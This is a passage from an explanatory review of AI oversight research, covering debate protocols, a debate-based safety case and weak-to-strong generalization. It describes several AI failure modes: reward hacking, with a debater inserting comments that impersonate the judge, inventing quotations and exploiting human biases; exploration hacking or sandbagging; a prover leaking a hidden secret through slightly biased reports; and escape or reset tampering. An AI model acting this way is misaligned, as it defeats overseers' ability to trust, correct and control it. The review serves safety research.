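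Reading whole memory states is still a burden if the memory holds, say, a long contract. Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020, reduces this burden by letting a player question a separate copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. The copy doesn't know which detail is in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. The judge can then ask about only the few details that matter for one step. For players with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time even to check.

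Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human judgements is enough to judge a debate about a polynomial-time calculation, with a judge whose running time is linear in the length of one query. For example, a person checking a contract would read a fixed number of sentences, regardless of the contract's length. They extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, and formalise the main theorem for that case in Lean.

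The theorem has three limits. It assumes that the players have the same oracle as the judge, which in practice means that both models must predict human judgements correctly. It also treats the oracle's answers as true, so it proves that a short debate reaches the same verdict as a very long human review, but not that the review would be right. Finally, the prover must be able to produce the full argument in steps that people could check. For a large software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

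### When nobody can find the flaw

In recursive debate, the prover splits a claim into a few subclaims, the critic challenges one, and the prover splits only that one further, so the full argument never has to be written out. In 2020, Barnes described a serious weakness in this approach, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest prover can split an easy question into hard subclaims, so that both players know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

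In her example, x is the product of two large secret primes, and the prover claims that x is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The prover divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. The critic knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If x has 600 digits, the players need about 600 rounds to narrow the range to a single number, and a critic who guesses each time has almost no chance of reaching a factor.

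In this case the critic could show the judge the test result, but the rules only let it choose a subclaim. An open-ended argument may have no such test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't have this problem, because an honest critic has enough compute to check the full argument. But the players' work grows with the length of that argument, which recursive debate was meant to avoid.

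### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, turns the critic into an estimator that assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong, and it can't benefit from a flaw that neither player can find.

The rules fix a depth d, which is the number of times the players split a claim, and a number ρ that describes how sensitive the argument may be. The debate starts as follows:

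1. The prover answers the question with yes or no.
2. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
3. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.

Each later round concerns one claim and the estimator's current probability for it:

1. The prover declares this probability too high, too low or about right.
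2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers determine whether the claim is true.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies for the claim. The prover gains if the old probability was wrong in the direction it declared and loses if the error was in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

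In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

For example, the estimator might give a claim a probability of 0.9. The prover says this is too high and splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for it to hold. If the estimator then gives a probability of only 0.7 to both being true, its estimates are inconsistent, and the prover earns an average of 0.2 times the round's weight.

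The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 2 and three splits, the prover can earn at most 1/16 for its first answer, then 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in the following rounds, and 1 when the human judges. The estimator therefore still loses some reward in the last round for a mistake that it spreads thinly in the first.

The estimator can also counter obfuscation. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but gives zero probability to all ten being true. It can therefore reject the main claim without finding the flaw. If the prover picks a true subclaim, the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again, the next error is about 0.01.

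### What the theorem requires

The main theorem compares the prover's average reward when it is right with its reward when it is wrong. For completeness, some prover has to know the answers to all the subclaims in its argument, and the argument has to be stable, a condition that limits how far small errors can spread. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For soundness, every prover has an estimator that holds its average reward to

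(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. With ρ = 2 and three splits, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/16, while one that is right half the time earns at most 1/32 plus η.

A corollary turns this into an equilibrium guarantee. If the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions at equilibrium. The guarantee requires the two completeness conditions to hold on nearly all questions and η to equal ε/ρ^(d+1). The corollary does not establish that training reaches such an equilibrium.

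The second main condition is comparable compute. The estimator doesn't need to solve the subclaims. It only needs probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth on average. The proof constructs them by correction:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers.
2. Look for a test, among those the prover could carry out, that distinguishes the current probabilities from the true answers.
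3. If there is one, shift the probabilities so that they do better on that test, and repeat.

Each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. The finished estimator needs a circuit of size proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question, and each part of the circuit may call the prover.

This counts as comparable in complexity theory because it is a polynomial multiple of the prover's effort when q and ρ are constants and d grows only logarithmically. But with five subclaims per split, three splits, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about four trillion times n, ignoring constant factors. A trained estimator might need far less, since this is only an upper limit from one proof. The construction proves that a good estimator of this size exists, but nobody can carry it out in practice because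 step 2 requires the true answers.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 90% chance. People could hardly judge such a small difference reliably, but it determines whether the conclusion is probably false or probably true.

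The formal definition also covers dependent errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If exactly one of the 100 subclaims in the example is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then every subclaim has a 99% chance of being true but the conclusion is certainly false. Here ε is 0.01, so ρ must be at least 100 for ρε to reach 1.

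A conclusion that rests on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it, and 66 of them do. The claim loses its majority only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. But if only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 50.

Without stability, an estimator could defend a badly wrong probability for the main claim by making tiny errors in many subclaims, and an honest prover would get almost no reward for exposing any one of them. The protocol then rejects correct arguments as well as wrong ones. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but doesn't help a dishonest prover. The prover needs only one stable way to split each claim into subclaims, even if it knows many unstable ones.

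Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when people judge uncertain evidence. Mathematical proofs are a clear exception, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest that software such as Lean could check mathematical subclaims while debate handles the rest. Many real arguments combine mathematical proof with uncertain evidence, and nobody has yet established how many of them have a stable version.

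The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the proof of the main theorem invalid. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the separate error probability of each subclaim instead.

### An optimal protocol and its limit

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues replace the estimator with a critic that samples subclaims at random:

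1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Together these answers must imply the claim, or the prover loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the players repeat the procedure on it.
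4. After d splits, a person checks the last subclaim. The prover wins if its answer is right.

The measure in step 2, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability condition. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the conclusion if all were reversed. The critic weights the sub-answers so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity. The critic then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

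This guarantees the critic a reasonable chance of finding a false subclaim. If the main claim is false, the prover's wrong sub-answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block sum to at least 1, and all the weights together sum to at most ρ, so the critic picks a wrong sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d splits, the critic reaches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

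| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Sensitivity | Chance of exposing a false claim, one split | Three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 must be true | 100 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Majority of 99, 50 claimed true | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| Majority of 99, 66 claimed true | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |

In the last case, about 270 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 99% probability, although the full argument contains nearly a million subclaims at the lowest level. The critic only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. This is easy for a simple rule such as a majority, but a complicated rule over q subclaims could require the critic to consider up to 2^q blocks.

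This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier theorem covers only an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so an honest player does best whatever its opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's right strategy depends on the prover it faces. The honest prover still has to know the correct answers to its subclaims and find a way to split them that stays within the sensitivity limit.

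Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose a checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest critic's help and can only learn about human judgements by asking for them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the lowest-level questions are all different, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

queries. With 95% reliability and three splits, that is at least 53 queries for the majority with 66 supporting studies, and at least 900,000 when all 100 subclaims must hold at every split.

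In the simplest case, a conclusion depends on 100 answers all being right. If someone changes one of them at random, a checker that examines m of the answers finds the change with probability only m/100.

The lower bound counts the critic's queries together with the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which a person answers only a constant number of questions. A critic that predicts human judgements well can save people's time, but it has to work through the questions itself.

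The new protocol matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so better rules alone can't make highly sensitive arguments easy to check. Li and colleagues point out that all previous theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box. Further progress would need an assumption about how people judge, or perhaps a way to exploit the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. They consider it implausible that anyone could use the method behind Shamir's theorem, because that would require something like reading the code of human judgement.

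### Oversight with a single prover

Every debate theorem assumes that one of the two players is honest. Developers who can't trust any of their models might not be able to provide such a player. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore ask what a judge can verify with one untrusted prover.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such method can be efficient for every calculation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the calculation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false result then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be wrong, so the judge can find a wrong answer by checking a random sample. If ε is 0.3, the chance that 80 random checks all miss is below 0.7⁸⁰,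 which is less than one in a trillion.

The judge also has to make sure that the prover doesn't invent new answers during the check. Guan and colleagues solve this by rewinding. The developers control the computer that runs the prover, so they can save its state and restore it later:

1. The prover carries out the calculation and encodes a complete record of it, including the oracle's answers.
2. The judge saves the prover's state and asks about one position in the record.
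3. The judge restores the saved state and asks about another position. The prover has no memory of the first question, so its answers can't depend on each other.
4. The judge uses these answers to check that the record is consistent, then compares a random sample of the recorded oracle answers with the oracle itself.

In one run of the main theorem's protocol, the judge accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Repeating the protocol makes this probability as small as the judge wants. The number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't grow with the calculation. After reading the calculation's description once in advance, the judge needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. Chen and colleagues' protocols either require more work from the judge or rely on cryptography and protect only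 against provers with limited computing power.

Guan and colleagues tested a version of the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that sees only six pixels at a time and classifies 59.4% of random views correctly. The calculation queried it on up to 67 million views and took a majority vote. The judge needed only about 80 queries to check the result, with an error probability of about one in a trillion.

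The paper acknowledges that this is a proof of concept. For a plain majority vote, the judge could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many views. The experiments also used images selected because the vote was robust. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the calculation itself, although this ratio would fall with a slower oracle.

Rewinding removes the need for an honest opponent, but it requires complete control over the prover. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes anywhere the judge doesn't restore, such as on another computer. The protocol also needs the whole calculation as a fixed circuit, whereas players in a recursive debate can divide the argument as they go. Robustness is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust calculation has sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, so a chain of 100 steps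 that must all be right is a poor candidate for either method.

### Evidence that has to stay private

Sometimes the judge shouldn't see the evidence. An employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights without reading their medical records. A company may want to prove that a new drug passes certain tests without revealing the molecule's structure. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, and such proofs exist for a wide range of ordinary calculations.

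In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no general method of this kind exists for calculations with an oracle, even if the judge can take much longer than the calculation itself. The result also holds under a weaker requirement, which allows some information to leak as long as the judge can't recover the whole secret or another one that would pass the same check.

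The proof uses a huge table of random bits that the oracle reveals one entry at a time. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, with 0 meaning the molecule passes. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and that row's label is the secret.

1. Suppose the table has no such row, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros and otherwise behaves like an honest prover.
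2. Compare this with a second table in which the chosen row really does contain only zeros. There the claim is true, and an honest prover would send exactly the same messages.
3. A judge that never looks up the chosen row receives the same information in both cases, so it must reach the same verdict.
4. To be right in both cases, the judge has to look up that row. It can only do so if it knows the row's label, which is the secret.

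Adding a second player doesn't help keep the evidence private. If both players know the secret, a dishonest one can simply give it to the judge. If only the prover knows it, the critic and the judge together are in the same position as the single judge in the proof. Debate can therefore reduce the work of checking, but it can't in general keep evidence private. The theorem doesn't rule out private checks for particular calculations, and real test results are not independent random bits.

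Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way around the limit. If the oracle digitally signs each answer, the judge can confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the question again. The prover collects the signed answers, keeps them secret, and uses a standard zero-knowledge method to prove that it holds validly signed answers that lead to its conclusion. This works for every calculation that uses an oracle, assuming a common kind of cryptographic hash function is secure, and the judge's work stays small.

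They present signatures as a new approach to scalable oversight that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust calculation. This claim is most convincing when the oracle is a database or a laboratory instrument that can sign its answers automatically. The signer sees every question, so the evidence isn't private from it. A human oracle has to answer every question in the calculation and sign each answer, and debate was originally meant to reduce this work.

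## From debate theorems to trained debaters

Debate theorems describe players that use their best or near-best strategies. They don't establish that training produces such players, or that a model which debates well in training will behave well in use. Researchers at UK AISI set out the missing steps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

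### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a slightly superhuman model that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre, where it receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The developers train the model through prover-estimator debate and keep doing so while it is in use.

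The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. The remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

Each claim depends on further ones. The table lists the main links and their current support, including results published since the sketch.

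| Claim | Link | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient players near equilibrium can exist | Proof for prover-estimator debate | Theorem, with conditions |
| 1 | Training has stopped improving the players | Reward curves, matches between old and new versions | Experiment |
| 1 | They have reached a global equilibrium, not just a local one | Proofs for much simpler games | Open |
| 1 | The model hasn't avoided strategies that would earn more | Proposed tests | Open |
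| 2 | Debate gives the same answer as a full review of every argument | Proof for stable arguments | Theorem, with conditions |
| 2 | The arguments that matter are stable | None yet | Open |
| 2 | A full review would reach the truth | Informal reasoning | Open |
| 2 | Judges have no large systematic errors | Trials with known answers | Experiment, with mixed results |
| 3 | Continued training keeps errors rare | Regret bounds for convex losses | Open for neural networks |
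| 4 | Serious harm takes several errors in one run | Threat modelling | Expert judgement |

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They identify three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code in the outputs and escape from the datacentre) but work through only the first.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Many alignment cases instead justify a finished system at deployment. This objection applies less to the debate sketch because it specifies how to train the model and how to keep correcting it. However, the sketch does not address hazards outside its three threats in a comparable way.

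### Convergence and exploration

A training run can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player. For example, suppose the critic never raises a certain kind of objection. The prover's careless answers keep winning, so training doesn't correct them, and it never rewards the critic for an objection the critic doesn't try. Both players' scores stay steady, even though a critic that raised the objection could win.

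Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that an equilibrium can be computed in linear time when one player commits to a strategy first and the game is small enough to write out as a table. A debate between language models is far too large for such a table. Training may also take much longer than the proof implies, because turning a model's intuitions into step-by-step arguments could require enormous trees of subclaims.

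A capable model could also hold back on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. It might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They list six ways to look for such evidence, including these two:

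- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. If these earn much more than the trained model's answers, the trained model may be holding back.
- Freeze one player and continue training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

The first test needs a trusted model good enough to find the missing strategies. The second is weaker when both players are copies of one model, because the opponent may be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues expect that a robust guarantee will require new methods for examining the model's internals. An advantage of their approach is that nobody has to define or detect scheming, only to establish whether the model is getting less reward than it could. But this helps only if the reward favours correct answers.

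### Judges and deployment

Systematic mistakes by judges are a bigger problem than random ones, which tend to average out over training. A model that lies to a judge who accepts 5% of false claims at random still loses 95% of the time. But if the judge accepts every false claim that cites an impressive-looking statistic, the model can learn to cite one each time. In the sketch, another model usually simulates the human judge, so developers have to limit both the humans' systematic errors and the errors in the simulation.

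The structure of debate can also mislead a perfectly careful judge. A prover could define a term differently in two subclaims, so that both are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't check for consistency between subclaims.

To keep errors rare in deployment, the developers continue to debate and score the model's actions. Christiano's bound on the total loss from T decisions was proportional to ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the delay before retraining. That bound assumes a perfect training objective. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, with an objective that is wrong in a share ε′ of cases, the bound would be proportional to

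ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so further training doesn't reduce the average loss below about ρε′. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, ignoring constant factors. After that, errors in the objective matter more than the delay in retraining.

The case also assumes that errors don't accumulate across runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to ensure this, but the model could interfere with the reset. Separate copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they would reason in the same way.

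### When honesty leaves room for hidden aims

A model could satisfy the honesty claims and still use its arguments for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A prover could correctly establish that it is, while choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance.

The analysis uses doubly-efficient debate with random human judgements. The calculation has T steps, each producing a bit. A number K limits how much small changes in the step probabilities can affect the result, and d is about 150 times K.

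1. At each step, the prover reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The protocol draws the bit using that probability.
2. The cross-examiner estimates the same probability from its own samples. It challenges the report if the two differ by at least 1/(2d).
3. After a challenge, the judge takes samples too and rules against the prover if the report is off by at least 1/(4d).
4. If nobody challenges a report, the last bit decides the debate.

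The prover also knows a secret Q, which is either 1 or −1. It adds ΔQ to each honest estimate, so every report is slightly too high or slightly too low. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d) and both players take enough samples, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the calculation's true probability of ending in "yes". Meanwhile, the transcript reveals an amount of information about Q that is at least proportional to

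h · min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about Q, in bits. The proof assumes that no step is nearly certain to give 0 or 1.

The factor Δ²T is easiest to understand with coin tosses. Shifting a fair coin's probability of heads by Δ changes the expected number of heads in T tosses by ΔT, while chance alone typically changes the number by about √T/2. The shift becomes noticeable once ΔT is comparable to √T, or when Δ²T is around 1. With K = 1, the largest permitted Δ is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A long debate can therefore reveal almost the whole secret even though each report reveals little.

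Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner also challenge the average error over the last W reports. This catches steady shifts of about 1/(d√W) or more. An honest prover still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while a prover with such a shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to check more steps, though, and the defence covers only steady shifts. A prover could raise the odd-numbered reports and lower the even-numbered ones when Q is 1, and do the opposite when Q is −1. The errors would then cancel in the average, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the secret.

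The result means that rewarding a model for winning debates during training doesn't determine which winning argument it chooses. A model with a hidden aim could pursue it without lowering its reward, even at equilibrium. Adding a reward for accurate reports may not prevent this, because the model may give the hidden aim more weight. The theorem doesn't establish that training would create such an aim, and the paper includes no experiments with trained models. The paper also measures only what a transcript reveals, not whether the judge notices it or changes their mind.

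UK AISI's agenda raises the same problem for open-ended tasks such as writing code. These tasks usually have a huge number of valid solutions, and a model could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack or contains a hidden message. The institute is looking for a way to make the model choose among valid solutions at random, which it calls unexploitable search.

### What judges gain from watching debates

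Most early experiments tested whether debate helped a judge choose the right answer, not whether training reached an equilibrium. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of these experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, when only the debaters could read the source text, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer. In 2024, debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges that couldn't see the source text. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

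Carro and colleagues tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. The debaters had no private text, and their advantage over the judges was general ability. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. In the main one, people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help. The improvement is substantial, but guessing would give 50%. The researchers also designed the questions so that about half the participants would start from a wrong belief. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

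Language models gained less when they acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall wasn't statistically significant. These experiments used untrained debaters, so they don't show whether judges would still do better if the debaters had been trained to persuade them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge who sees all the evidence. On code and logic problems, debate improved judgements only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. The judge may therefore have benefited more from a better second opinion than from the exchange of arguments that debate theorems analyse.

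Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the condition on judges more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by repeating an early framing, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or making the speech longer. They used each technique to accuse the true culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

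Among 369 participants, the techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical debates might produce a smaller shift. The result means that training could reward a debater for something other than being right, though it doesn't mean that liars have an advantage, since both sides can use these techniques.

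### What happens when models train on debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading comprehension questions where the judge could see only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. The training improved judge accuracy. This is an empirical result from the setting where debate had already done best.

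*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, tested whether debate stops a model from exploiting its judge. The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

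| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

The two-point gain from debate is modest and is based on only three runs without debate and four with it. The difference was larger later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas with Bob her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

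Kenton and colleagues also tested convergence by having Alice and Bob play against earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first, but after about 40% of training neither was consistently getting better, and their strategies showed no clear sign of cycling. This is evidence that training had settled, though possibly only into a local equilibrium.

Other results concern whether honest players can win. Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating Alice. He learned to attack almost every solution. Against a weaker judge, he invented quotations and errors. Without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing long criticisms, so the main experiments limited him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They note that concurrent work on easier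 problems also found that accuracy and exploitation of the judge increased together.

In a separate experiment, they used the correct answers to train Bob against a fixed version of Alice. He learned to recognise whether her solutions were right, but made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Completeness in a debate theorem requires an honest player that can persuade the judge, so his slow progress suggests a practical obstacle. However, the experiment doesn't test the theorems' protocols, because Bob wrote one criticism of a whole solution and nobody split the claim into subclaims.

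Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate. Both players started from a one-billion-parameter language model, and the experiments used reading questions from the same dataset as Arnesen and colleagues. A stronger model checked the final subclaims. In up to 100 rounds of training, the players failed to learn reliable reasoning and either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, and argue that small scale isn't the only cause.

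Guan and Hou's study comes closest to testing the equilibrium assumption, but it can't show that the protocol fails in general, because the model was tiny by current standards and the training game differed from the one in the theorem. Guan and Hou scored the estimator's probability for each subclaim separately, whereas in the theorem the estimator gives probabilities to combinations of answers and its loss equals the prover's gain. The estimator needs probabilities for combinations to reject an argument when it knows that one of ten subclaims is false but not which one.

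In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They gave models Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. They fitted curves relating general ability to performance in four oversight games, and used them to calculate the success of a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Across a total gap of 400 points, the success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. The games have different rules, so debate's higher figure doesn't prove that it is the best method. The researchers didn't train the players on the games, so the study doesn't test convergence or exploration.

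### Why the institute wants asymptotic guarantees

UK AISI sees a theorem as only one part of a safety case. It argues that experiments on current models may provide too little evidence about more capable ones, while full formal verification may be infeasible. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between these. It establishes what training would produce with enough resources, and experiments then have to show that real training comes close. The institute would combine the guarantee and these experiments with tests of the model's behaviour and evidence from its internals.

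Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. But some of these arguments would share weaknesses. If the exploration guarantee depends on interpretability, for instance, misreading the model's internals could undermine both the debate argument and the evidence meant to support it.

Even a complete debate argument would leave an error rate of ε, and the institute worries that a capable model could choose which cases to fail. It suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides anything important. Its researchers are also working on protocols for judges who are wrong on an unknown small share of questions. For example, if a verdict depends on 100 human judgements and up to two may be wrong, the protocol would check whether changing any two could reverse the verdict, and report uncertainty if so. Such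 a protocol would assume a limit on how many errors judges make, instead of assuming that they have no systematic errors, but someone still has to establish that limit.

Buhl and colleagues also hope that people are less likely to miss severe errors, which would make the remaining failures mostly harmless. They offer no proof of this, and their safety case doesn't rely on it. For settings where one bad action could cause a disaster, they have only early ideas, such as applying debate to proposed actions before the model takes them.

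## Weak supervisors and stronger students

Developers use debate to help the judge reach better verdicts, but in weak supervision they leave the supervisor's errors in the training labels and hope that a more capable student won't learn them. Experiments show that this often works to some degree, but the theorems that explain why apply to students much simpler than a language model.

### A small teacher for a large model

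Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model takes the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the teacher.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels for new examples.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

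They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one experiment, the teacher was the old image classifier AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.6%. A student built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher's accuracy and that ceiling, or about 42% of the gap.

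The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered from the teacher's labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own answers (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% in some closer pairs | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
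| Preferred replies | Roughly 10% | Training the student on the text of the replies first (10–20 points more) |

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the result was weakest for predicting which replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. Students also learned some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked during the first pass through the training data and then fell. On the language datasets, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

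*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) repeated the set-up on three of the language datasets with open models, using 28 smaller language models as teachers and Qwen-7B as the student. It studied which teachers produce good students, so its main results are correlations, not shares of the gap. Among the smaller teachers, size was a poor predictor of the student's performance.

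### A bound from disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. They measure error as the average squared difference from the true answer. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The theorem has three conditions:

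- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
- The true function is in this set.
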